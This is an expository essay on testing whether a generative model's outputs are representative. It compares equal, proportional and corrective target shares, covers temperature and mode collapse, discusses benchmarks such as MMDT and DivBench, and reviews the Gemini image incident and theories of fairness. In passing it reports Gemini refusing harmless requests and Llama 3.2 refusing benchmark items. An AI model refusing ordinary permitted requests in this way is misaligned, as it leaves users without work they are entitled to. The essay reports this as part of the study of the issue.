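# Measuring whether a model's answers are representative: equal shares, proportional shares and how to test for them

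## What it means for a model's answers to be representative

Many requests for text or images from a generative AI model have more than one good answer. Someone who types "show me a nurse" into an image model hasn't said whether the nurse should be a woman or a man, young or old, Filipino or Norwegian, but the picture will still show a particular kind of person. One picture reveals little about the model's tendencies, while a hundred pictures made from the same request show roughly how often each kind of nurse appears. People who ask whether those proportions are right usually ask whether the pictures are "representative". The word has several meanings, and the same hundred pictures can be representative in one sense but not in another.

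Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this trial in *Beyond the Prompt*. They asked six publicly downloadable image models for a photorealistic portrait of a nurse, using a plain wording and four others that put "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before the word "portrait". They generated 100 images for each wording on each model and labelled each image by hand as male or female. All 3,000 nurses were women. In 2023, 87 per cent of registered nurses in the United States were women, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Gupta and Brown (2026) use in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

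A request is underspecified when it leaves open a feature that any answer has to include. "Show me a nurse" is underspecified because it leaves open the nurse's gender. Pictures of female and male nurses are both valid options, because either would satisfy the request. The output distribution is the share of a model's answers that falls into each category when someone makes the same request many times. In the hospital study, it was 100 per cent women and 0 per cent men. A reference distribution is the measured share of each category in a real population, such as the labour figures of 87 and 13 per cent. The target distribution is the share that each category ought to have in the output distribution.

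A reference distribution becomes a target, called a proportional target, only when someone decides that the model's answers should match it. A tester could instead give every category the same share (a uniform target), or give under-represented categories more than their present share to offset exclusion or stereotype (a corrective target). Gupta and Brown score the same images in two ways. Their "stereotype score" is the distance of the male share from 50 per cent, and their "amplification gap" is the female share in the images minus the female share in the workforce. If all 100 nurses in a batch are female, the stereotype score is 50, the worst possible, but the amplification gap is only 13 points.

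The choice between equal and proportional shares can decide whether a model's answers count as representative. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), 91.5 per cent of the nurse images showed women. That is 41.5 points from an equal split, the benchmark the study used, but 4.5 points from the share of women among American nurses. A proportional test also requires a choice of workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the share of men in generated images with both US and global labour figures for 75 professions.

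### Why one request gives many answers

Answers vary because the software draws them partly at random. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T.

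A model writing a sentence about a nurse might reach a point where the next word must be "she" or "he", with probabilities of 87 and 13 per cent. At temperature 1, about 87 sentences in 100 will have "she". At temperature 0.5 the figure is about 98, and at temperature 2 it is about 72. At temperature 0 the software always chooses the most likely token, so all 100 sentences have "she".

The model in this example has learned the workforce shares exactly, but its answers at temperature 0 don't reflect them. Always picking the most likely answer is sensible when guessing the gender of one unknown nurse, since "she" will be right 87 times in 100. Over 100 separate requests, however, the same rule returns the largest category every time. When the answers are more specific, the rule can even miss the largest group. Suppose a model asked for a physicist gives one German name a probability of 30 per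 cent and seven British names 10 per cent each. The rule returns the German every time, although British physicists hold 70 per cent of the probability. The usual term for a concentration of answers on one or a few of the valid options is mode collapse, and training can cause it as well as a low temperature.

Most image models instead start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the request remains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture. The model has no stored probability for "woman" that a tester could look up, so the only way to learn the shares is to generate pictures and count. Gupta and Brown used 20 seeds for each of five wordings, which gave them 100 images per occupation and model.

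The number of women in a batch of 100 answers varies by chance. If each nurse a model produced had an 87 per cent chance of being a woman, about 19 batches in 20 would contain between 81 and 93 women. Fewer than one batch in a million would contain only women, so chance does not explain the result for nurses in the hospital study.

### What people mean by "representative"

Statisticians quarrelled over the word long before anyone applied it to AI. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced its uses in four papers of 1979 and 1980, which covered non-scientific writing, scientific writing, the statistical literature and the history of the idea. As Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur recount in *The William Kruskal Legacy* (2007), the series describes how probability sampling grew out of a loose and ill-defined notion of representativeness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity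 for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the first two papers:

- praise for the data, with no argument behind it;
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favours one kind of case over another;
- a miniature of the population;
- a typical or ideal case;
- coverage of the population's variety;
- a vague term that the writer makes precise later on.

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, count nine interpretations of "representative" across the three papers of 1979. They match three of these interpretations to sampling methods: the absence of selective forces to random sampling, the miniature to quota sampling, and the typical case to deliberate selection.

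Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy brought this history to machine learning in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021). They call "representative" a "suitcase word", one that holds several meanings, and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". Three of those meanings matter most for a batch of model answers.

In the typical sense, a case is representative if it is an ordinary example of its kind. A single picture, such as one of a female nurse, can be representative in this way. But people's ideals can easily distort their ideas of what is ordinary. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose one with few black or foreign-born residents, admitted that such a population was unusual for an industrial city, and left Muncie's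 black residents out of their results. Readers still took the book as a portrait of America.

A sample is a proportionate match, or miniature, of the population when each category has the same share in both. This is what pollsters usually mean by representative. Coverage requires only that every relevant kind appear, in any proportion, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken it to Noah's Ark. They found that, of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021, 61 per cent appealed to coverage and 14 per cent to the miniature (a paper could do both). Ten papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

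Four imaginary batches of nurse pictures show how the meanings come apart, with the American workforce as the population.

| Batch of 100 | Typical: every picture shows the commonest kind | Proportionate match to 87 women and 13 men | Coverage: both kinds appear | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women, 0 men | yes | no, 13 women too many | no | 0 |
| 99 women, 1 man | no | no, 12 women too many | yes | 0.08 |
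| 87 women, 13 men | no | yes | yes | 0.56 |
| 50 women, 50 men | no | no, 37 women too few | yes | 1 |

The last column gives Shannon entropy, one of the measures that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest for coverage. It is the negative sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, and it is highest when all shares are equal. Anyone who scores coverage by entropy is therefore treating equal shares as the target, perhaps without noticing. Requiring only that every kind appear is a much weaker standard, which a sample with one man in a hundred would meet.

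"Representative" can also mean the absence of selective forces, which describes how a sample was drawn rather than what it contains. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, which helped to make random sampling standard, used the word to describe the sampling method. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that a properly random sample can still fail to be a miniature of the population. The core sample of a large American mental-health survey was 47.5 per cent male when the country was 49.1 per cent male, and the researchers reweighted their data to correct for this. Random draws in a survey come from the population itself and match it on average, but a model's answers are drawn from probabilities produced by training. Drawing at random does not make those probabilities match any population, so a tester has to look at what the answers contain.

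Even when "representative" is precisely defined, a claim that answers are representative needs to specify which attribute and which people it concerns (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023, *Representation in AI Evaluations*). A batch of 87 women and 13 men matches American registered nurses on gender, but it could consist entirely of white people under thirty. Chasalow and Levy note that matching on every attribute at once is impossible because the attributes and their combinations are unlimited.

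The most useful meaning also depends on the purpose. Bergman and colleagues discuss test data for a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese text would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, so the detector could score well overall while failing in Angola or Mozambique. They therefore want the test data to cover each community well, whatever its size. This argument about test data does not carry over directly to the pictures a model should produce, where showing few Angolans may be a fault for other reasons or not a fault.

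### Three things called calibration

Distributional calibration is the agreement between a model's output distribution over the valid options and a target distribution. Total variation distance is one measure of the disagreement. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For 100 nurses who are all female, the distance is 0.13 from the workforce's shares and 0.5 from an equal split.

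"Calibration" more often refers to confidence. A model is well calibrated in that sense if, of the answers to which it attaches 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent are correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, place both ideas in one framework with four kinds of miscalibration:

- Semantic miscalibration is the mismatch between confidence and correctness, as when a model firmly states that "strawberry" contains two Rs.
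- Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to follow a distribution that the request itself lays down, such as the rolls of a fair die.
- Distributional miscalibration is the collapse of many valid answers into a narrow, stereotyped few.
- Metacognitive miscalibration is misjudgement of the model's own competence, as when it spends a thousand tokens on working out 2 + 3.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may correctly say, with well-placed confidence, that 87 per cent of American nurses are women, and then draw 100 women when asked to draw 100 nurses. The shares a model states when asked to describe a distribution are called a verbalised distribution, and they are poor evidence of what it will do. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models could repeat that a biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but sampled from probabilities that did not match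 that figure.

A user who asks for a roll of a fair die has set the target at one sixth per face, but a user who asks for a nurse hasn't specified a target, so the tester has to choose one. The two cases are harder to separate in practice, and Hu and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Under the probabilistic heading, they mention a model that chose the name "Avery" 40 times more often than expected from the US population, so the target in that example comes from a population.

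For the distributional kind, their framework requires "a reference distribution" but does not specify which one. They write that it must be estimated for the task or the population, and warn that the reliability of a result depends on how the tester defines this distribution. Their discussion mentions several candidates that may differ, including the range of human preferences, the variety in the source data and the output of human writers. The definition also covers only collapse, and a model can miss the target without collapsing. For example, a model that draws 50 female and 50 male nurses has not collapsed, but it is further from a proportional target than a model that draws only women. Hu and colleagues reserve "calibration" for agreement with something empirical, so applying the term to a uniform or corrective target, which rests on a judgement about what the shares should be, goes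 beyond their usage.

A tester therefore first decides whether a request calls for a spread of answers, then chooses the target, and then sets the categories and reference figures. Next, the tester collects the answers, sorts them into categories and checks whether the gap between the answers and the target falls within a tolerance band, which is the deviation the tester declared acceptable in advance. The tester does all this before trying to bring the answers closer to the target.

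## Deciding whether a request calls for a spread of answers

Varied answers help with some requests and cause errors in others. A model should always answer Paris when asked for the capital of France, but it should not give everyone who asks for a story idea the same one. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) reviews research on varied output and argues that the value of variation depends on the purpose of the task.

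For most requests, the questions in this table determine whether the answers should vary. The tester asks them in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Example | Should the answers vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user ask for a random result? | "Roll a fair die" | Yes, across separate answers, in the shares that the request sets |
| Does the evidence settle one answer? | "What is the capital of France?" | No |
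| Does the wording or context fix the feature under test? | "A German soldier in 1943", tested for race | No |
| Does the user want a depiction that leaves the feature open? | "A nurse", tested for gender | Yes, across separate answers |
| Does the user want recommendations? | "Name ten physicists I should read about" | Usually, inside the list and within the user's stated tastes |
| Does the user want a view on a disputed question? | "Should voting be compulsory?" | Usually, inside one answer |

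The tester should ask these questions about one feature of the answer at a time. The context more or less fixes the race and sex of a German soldier in 1943, but it leaves his age and rank open. Dhingra gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and dosage limits shouldn't vary, but a good answer offers a range of treatments. Some requests are still hard to classify, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), which sorts tasks by the kind of variety they call for, acknowledges that a task may fit several of its categories or none.

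When a question has two valid answers, sometimes every response should give both. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden was president until 20 January and Donald Trump was afterwards, so every response should name both. Nobody would want a model to name only Biden in about 5 per cent of its responses and only Trump in the rest, to match their shares of the year.

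Users want recommendations that suit them, which narrows the range, but Dhingra warns that recommendations that fit too closely show people more of what they already know. If a user asks for British physicists, a tester can check whether the list covers a range of genders or periods, but shouldn't expect a range of nationalities.

### When the context has already fixed the answer

Google's chatbot Gemini is the best-known example of a model varying its answers when it shouldn't have. Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. On 20 February, an X user posted pictures Gemini had made of "a 1943 German soldier", according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). Images that spread that week showed Black and Asian people as Nazi-era soldiers and a Black woman as an American founding father, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would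 sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, though AP could not verify which prompts had produced them. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February and apologised the next day.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the request describes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

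On this account, Google was right to want a range but applied it in the wrong places. The explanation is incomplete, though. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the model itself or the prompts that reached it. Some complaints also had nothing to do with history. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduces a post from a user who tried and failed to get a picture of a white man. That request specified the man's race, so no knowledge of history was needed to recognize that it did not call for a range.

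A rule based only on a prompt's wording would not have prevented the pictures of soldiers. In 2022 OpenAI began diversifying the people in images from its DALL-E model whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes the announcement. "A 1943 German soldier" doesn't specify race or gender either, so it would trigger the same rule. Deciding which requests call for a spread of answers therefore requires considering what the words imply. Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, starting with paying users, and NBC Los Angeles reported that the company had improved its evaluation sets in the meantime.

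In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for this mistake, which they call "overkill fairness". They chose 46 historical groups whose members all shared a race or gender, such as the Founding Fathers (white men) and the Combahee River Collective (Black women). They asked eight image models for the faces of each group, using two or three wordings, and labelled race and gender with an automatic classifier, FairFace. A model's score is the share of its outputs that don't match the group, so 0 is perfect. DALL-E 3 did best, with 0.449, and Nova Canvas did worst, with 0.636.

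Xu and colleagues conclude that the models sacrifice accuracy in pursuit of fairness, but their score counts every mismatch, whatever the cause. For example, drawing the Combahee River Collective as white women raises a model's "overkill" score, although that is the opposite mistake. Flux scored 0.561 on the historical groups, but a push for diversity is unlikely to explain this, because Flux had the least even output of the models on ordinary requests about jobs, education and the like. Labelling errors also raise the score. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, checked FairFace's labels against human labels on 100 generated images and found that it got race wrong in about a fifth of them. At that error rate, even a flawless image model would score about 0.2.

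Xu and colleagues also asked image-reading models to pick the historically accurate portrait from a pair. Lower scores are better on this test, and guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.152. Llama 3.2 scored 0.995, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its refusals, so the score doesn't distinguish refusals from misplaced diversity. A tester can separate the two by counting refusals apart from wrong answers and recording which groups the model put in place of the right one.

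In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) test for both too much and too little variety. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 requests that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that fix gender and 20 that fix race. The meaning of a word can fix a feature ("actress"), and so can an institution's rules (only men can become pope) or the historical record (no woman has been president of the United States). They generated 100 images per request and calculated precision and recall from the categories that appeared. Precision is the share of those categories that belong there, so it is 50 per cent for gender if pictures of a pope include women as well as men. Recall is the share of the possible categories that appear, so pictures of a farmer that show only men score 50 per cent for gender.

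Nearly all the models had high precision, but recall varied widely and was often low, so too little variety was a more common fault than inserting people who didn't belong. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, inserted more people who didn't belong but had the best recall and the best combined score. DALL-E 3 and versions of Flux had high precision, but both did badly on the historical groups in MMDT. The requests differ, but this contrast is another reason to doubt that most of the MMDT mismatches come from a pursuit of diversity.

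DivBench also shows how much the sorting depends on who does it. Friedrich and colleagues leave gender open for "housekeeper" but treat "maid" as female, and they list "olympic medal winner" among the requests that fix race, which is hard to defend. They describe their categorisation as one of many possible. Publishing the sorted list of requests lets other people challenge such choices.

### Facts about groups and guesses about individuals

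Two questions based on the same statistic can differ in whether they call for a spread of answers. Huang and colleagues collected 19 statistics about the United States, including unemployment, voter turnout, crime and life expectancy, with figures by gender, race or both. For each statistic, they wrote "objective" queries about which group has the highest or lowest figure. These have one correct answer. They also wrote "subjective" queries about individuals. In one, a supermarket security guard has to judge, from only their names, ages, genders and races, which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident.

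Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should apply a group's average to an individual, so a model should choose at random on the subjective queries. Random choice is a sensible way to detect bias when the model has to choose, but a random answer is poor advice for a real guard, who would be better off hearing that these details are no grounds for suspicion.

Accuracy on the objective queries is the share of correct answers. To measure spread, Huang and colleagues use normalised entropy, which is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 (always the same group) to 1 (equal shares). They then prove that high accuracy limits entropy. Suppose a question has k options and the model gives the correct one with probability a. The other options share the remaining 1 − a, and entropy is highest when they share it equally, with (1 − a)/(k − 1) each. The maximum normalised entropy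 is therefore

g(a) = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four options and an accuracy of 0.7, normalised entropy is at most about 0.68, which it reaches when the three wrong answers get 0.1 each. At an accuracy of 1, it must be 0. With k options, it can reach 1 only if accuracy is 1/k, the same as guessing at random.

Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between factuality and fairness, but the limit applies only when both scores come from the same set of answers. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of query can do well on both, as their results show. GPT-4o answered 95.6 per cent of the objective gender queries correctly. With two options, that accuracy allows a normalised entropy of at most 0.26, and the measured value was 0.03. On the plain subjective queries about gender, its entropy was 0.97. All six language models in the study scored above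 0.97 on those queries, although they answered between 84 and 97 per cent of the objective gender queries correctly. The limit held within each kind of query but did not force a compromise between them, as it would for a model that could not tell them apart.

Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran each subjective query 100 times with new random profiles, so the variation came from the changing names and details. The high entropy therefore shows that the models' choices hardly depended on gender, but it doesn't mean that the models would vary their answers to an identical request. When the prompt first stated which group had the highest figure, the choices moved towards the statistics. GPT-4o's choice of gender matched the statistic 64 per cent of the time, up from 54.

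Their overall fairness score is also a poor guide to spread. It combines entropy with a measure of how similar the answers to "highest" and "lowest" queries are, and a model that answers "male" to every query gets a perfect score. Midjourney's images for the objective gender queries had an entropy of 0.64 but a fairness score of 0.96.

The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o had the best average of accuracy and fairness among the language models (86 out of 100), and DALL-E 3 had the best among the image models (67.5). The language models got only 40 to 55 per cent of the objective race queries right, and the image models scored close to chance on both gender and race. The objective image requests were also questionable. They asked for "a person representing" the highest rate of something, but the group with the highest poverty rate may still be a minority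 of poor people, in which case a picture of someone from another group wouldn't be wrong.

### Separate answers and short lists

A portrait of one nurse can't show a spread of genders, so for such requests the spread can only appear across separate answers. A list gives one user several options, but a short list has too few places to reflect small groups well.

Suppose a group makes up 8 per cent of the relevant population and a model draws ten names at random from that population. Each name has a 92 per cent chance of coming from outside the group, so the chance that all ten do is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. Another 38 per cent of lists contain one member of the group, and 19 per cent contain two or more. The average is 0.8 members per list, so no single list can match the group's share exactly.

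A single list that omits the group is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but ten such lists in a row are strong evidence, because random drawing would leave the group out of all ten only about once in 4,000 tries. Longer lists help, but a list needs 36 names before the group has a 95 per cent chance of appearing.

But lists don't have to be random. A model that put one member of the group in exactly 80 per cent of its lists would keep the group's average share at 8 per cent and cut the proportion of lists with no members from 43 to 20 per cent. Putting one member in every list would raise the group's share to 10 per cent. That may be worth doing, but it can't be done for every group at once if there are twelve such groups and only ten places in a list.

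A language model writes a list one name at a time, and the names already on the list affect the next one. Ten names from one list can therefore have a different mix of groups than ten names from separate answers. If users ask for lists, a tester should collect lists and record both a group's share of all the names and the share of lists that include anyone from that group.

### Pluralism on disputed questions

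A written answer to a disputed question can contain several views, so the tester has to decide whether the spread should appear within one answer or across many. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. In a hypothetical population, 60 per cent of people might support compulsory voting, 30 per cent oppose it and 10 per cent want it for national elections only.

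- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable views, so every user reads about all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes on a given perspective faithfully. If a user asks for the case that an opponent would make, the model gives that case.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 100 separate answers, about 60 support compulsory voting, 30 oppose it and 10 want the compromise.

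For someone who wants advice, the Overton form is usually the best of these. With the distributional form, six users in ten would read only the case for compulsory voting and three in ten only the case against, and none of them would know that other users had received a different answer. But the distributional form is right when the model stands in for a population, for example when a researcher tries out a survey on it before asking people. It also suits answers too short to hold more than one view. Steering suits users who have named a perspective, though answers may still vary if that perspective belongs to a group whose members disagree, such as a whole country.

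The Overton form depends on a definition of "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree. A false belief can therefore be popular enough to pass as reasonable even when the evidence settles the question, and a model that includes it creates a false balance. Checking whether the evidence settles the question before considering opinion, as in the table above, avoids this. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a model could also state how much support each view has, though they note language models are bad at this.

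To test for Overton pluralism, a tester could survey people, group their replies into distinct views and list those with more than some minimum level of support. Precision is then the share of the views in the model's answer that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the answer covers. The list depends on the minimum chosen. At 15 per cent, for example, it would leave out the compromise on national elections.

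A model can improve on one form of pluralism while getting worse on another. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training, which fits a model to people's preferences, may reduce distributional pluralism. The same training may be compatible with the Overton form, since long chat answers usually include a few perspectives, a point that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats from earlier work. Other researchers train for the Overton form directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model. A tester who collects only one-word opinions could therefore find a narrow range in a model whose full answers cover the debate well.

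Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and broad labels such as a nationality can produce a stereotype of the people they describe. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless someone first limits the answers to a reasonable range. It also requires choosing a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open which one a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match.

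## Choosing between equal, proportional and corrective shares

Once a tester has decided that a request calls for a spread of answers, someone has to choose the shares. Researchers often do this without giving a reason. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on fairness in image models. Some studies measured the distance from equal shares, and others measured the distance from labour or census figures. The reviewers criticise one group of studies for aiming at equal shares "without a well-justified target".

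### Three ideas of diversity

The uniform, proportional and corrective targets grow out of different ideas of what makes a group diverse. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, separate these ideas with the example of a street festival. About 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs, attended Vancouver's celebration of Vaisakhi in 2017. Whether the crowd was diverse in religion depends on the concept:

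- On an egalitarian concept, a group is more diverse the closer its categories come to equal shares. The crowd was not diverse, because nearly everyone belonged to one religion.
- On a representative concept, a group is diverse if its shares resemble those of a reference population. The crowd was diverse if the main Sikh sects appeared in the same proportions as among North American Sikhs.
- On a normic concept, a group is diverse if few of its members belong to the category that people treat as the norm. The crowd was diverse because most of those present were not Christians, the norm in Canada.

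A uniform target applies the egalitarian concept, and a proportional target applies the representative concept. A corrective target draws on the normic concept but seldom applies it fully, because doing so would give the best score to a batch of physicists with no men. Most corrective targets are hybrids that start from population shares and raise some of them. Steel and colleagues describe one such hybrid in British Columbia, where organisers recruited members of the public to discuss a store of human tissue for health research. The organisers roughly matched census shares but guaranteed at least two places each to First Nations people and to people with genetic or chronic disabilities, whom the outcome might affect more than others.

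Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, describe a population in which a dominant ethnic group makes up 40 per cent and three others make up 20 per cent each, one of which has long faced exclusion. They compare two committees. The first is 60 per cent dominant group and 20 per cent each of two others, with nobody from the excluded group. The second is 60 per cent excluded group and 20 per cent each of the same two others, with nobody from the dominant group. The committees score the same on an egalitarian measure, because swapping the names of the groups changes nothing. The first is more representative, because its total variation distance from the population is 0.2 and the second's is 0.4. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest the opposite, but their figures don't support it. On a normic concept, the second committee scores much higher.

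The norm to correct can be hard to identify. Men hold more power than women in many societies, but the usual image of a nurse is a woman. A corrective target meant to counter the job's stereotype would add male nurses, but one meant to counter men's general advantage would not.

### Equal chances for people and equal shares for groups

Suppose a user asks a model to name one physicist, and 1,000 living physicists would be equally good answers. Of these, 900 are men and 100 are women. If the model gives each physicist the same chance, then on average each is named once in 1,000 answers, and 10 per cent of the answers are women.

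If the model gives the two groups equal shares, half of its answers are women, as if a coin toss decided the gender and someone was then drawn at random from that group. Each of the 100 women has a 1 in 200 chance (0.5/100) and each of the 900 men has a 1 in 1,800 chance (0.5/900), so each woman is nine times as likely to be chosen as each man.

The conflict is general. If women make up a share p of the eligible people and a share t of the answers, a woman's chance divided by a man's is

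[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − p) / p].

This equals 1 only when t = p. So people can have equal chances and groups can have equal shares only if the groups are the same size, and any compromise between the two goals sacrifices some of each.

| Women's share of answers | Each man's chance | Each woman's chance | Woman's chance divided by man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 500 | 2.25 |
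| 30% | 1 in 1,286 | 1 in 333 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 200 | 9 |

The bottom row shows equally qualified people with very unequal chances, and the top row shows nine men for every woman. People could object to either row as unequal, so a demand to "treat everyone equally" isn't enough to choose a target.

Using the pool of 1,000 also involves an unstated judgement about whom to count. If discrimination kept women out of physics, a pool of everyone who might have become a physicist would be closer to half women. A defender of equal shares can appeal to that larger pool, but naming today's female physicists more often does not directly help the women who never became physicists.

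### When real people gain from a mention

The unequal chances matter morally if the physicists have some claim to a mention. Broome's *Fairness* (1991) builds a theory on the idea of a claim, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets it out and defends it. Someone has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them amounts to a duty to them in particular. For example, parents owe their children attention. Someone who needs an onion for dinner would benefit from getting one, but very few people owe them one.

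Broome holds that fairness requires "that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". This requirement is purely comparative, so if two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, giving it to neither is perfectly fair, though often wasteful. The next fairest option is a lottery with equal odds, which gives them equal chances but unequal results. The lottery may still be the right choice because the winner benefits.

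If 1,000 physicists have equal claims, the theory supports giving each an equal chance of being named, and so a proportional target. The theory fits this case better than a single lottery, because a popular model answers the same request many times, and equal chances then produce nearly equal shares of the good itself. Over a million requests for one name, each physicist would get about 1,000 mentions, and roughly 19 in 20 of them would get between 940 and 1,060.

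To justify equal shares for groups on Broome's terms, someone would have to show that each woman's claim is nine times as strong as each man's. Broome allows claims to come from several sources, including needs, rights and debts of gratitude, and past exclusion could plausibly strengthen a woman's claim. But the figure of nine comes from the relative sizes of the groups. With 200 women and 800 men it would be four, even if every woman had faced the same obstacles. The best defence of equal shares is that a group's smallness is sometimes a rough sign of how much exclusion it has faced, but some groups are small simply because few such people exist.

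Philosophers also dispute what fairness requires when claims differ. Brad Hooker, whom Piller quotes, imagines a single dose of medicine that could save one person's life or another's little finger. He finds it absurd to hold a lottery that gives the finger even a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thinks the stronger claim should win. Piller replies that the example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit. He imagines instead that two people have finished a job early and one of them may go home. If one did far more of the work, Piller too would want that person to go. If the difference was slight, a lottery weighted towards the harder worker seems fair to him. A model asked to name physicists would name the most deserving person every time under Hooker's rule, however small the margin, while Broome's rule would give those just behind nearly the same chance. Broome's rule therefore offers an argument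 against mode collapse that doesn't depend on gender.

Critics of Broome have also objected that nobody could work out the weights for such a lottery. The philosopher Sharadin answers that this objection does not affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. A tester still has to choose the weights, though, and equal weights for everyone above some standard of merit may be the only ones anyone can defend in detail.

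The weakest part of the argument is the premise that physicists have a claim to be mentioned. A physicist may gain readers or invitations from a mention, but it isn't obvious that a company owes physicists a share of its model's answers. The case is stronger where many people rely on a model to find someone to hire, read or invite, because the answers then distribute opportunities. Restaurant owners and book authors also gain when a model recommends their work.

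None of this applies to a picture of an imaginary nurse. The woman in the picture doesn't exist, so she has no claim and gains nothing, and no male nurse loses a chance when the model draws her. The ninefold difference in the table, the most serious objection to equal shares among named people, doesn't apply to anyone here. The picture can still affect real people through what viewers come to believe about nurses, women and men.

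### What pictures do to viewers' beliefs

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that image search results under-represented women and exaggerated stereotypes. In their experiments, changing the mix of men and women in the results for an occupation could shift people's ideas of the real mix. People also rated results higher when they fitted the stereotype of a career. The researchers did not test for long-term changes in perception, according to the University of Washington's press release, *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

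In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) looked for lasting effects. Of the 450 participants, one group used Google Images to find and upload pictures of occupations, and another used Google News to find and upload written descriptions (summarised in Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*). A control group did the same task with neutral terms such as "apple" and "guitar" (Neuroscience News). Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation and took a test that infers associations from how quickly people sort words.

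People who had searched for pictures showed stronger gender associations than the other two groups, and the difference remained when they repeated the sorting test three days later. The results were similar for men and women, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Smith and colleagues cite both studies as grounds for concern about image models. This is reasonable but an extrapolation, because both studies used ordinary image searches. Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with words, using whatever mix of genders Google returned. Their experiment supports the view that pictures are a powerful way to pass on an association, but it can't show that an equal mix would weaken that association. Kay and colleagues varied the mix, so their result is more useful to a tester choosing a target.

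If viewers infer the real share of women from what they see, as that result suggests, then pictures with too many women mislead them just as pictures with too few do. Someone who wants viewers to have accurate beliefs should therefore prefer a proportional target. But some inaccuracy may be acceptable to someone who wants to loosen the link between a job and a gender, so that a girl doesn't rule out engineering or a boy nursing. The outcome that Guilbeault and colleagues measured belongs to this second concern, because a person who strongly associates nursing with women is not mistaken about the American workforce.

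### The case for equal shares

Setting a uniform target assumes that groups, not individuals, should be treated as equals. The best argument for it is that workforce figures reflect past discrimination as well as people's choices, so a model that copies them carries the results of that discrimination into new pictures and lists. Equal shares don't depend on those figures, and the tester needs no reference population to apply them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga trace egalitarian concepts to the ideal of equal participation.

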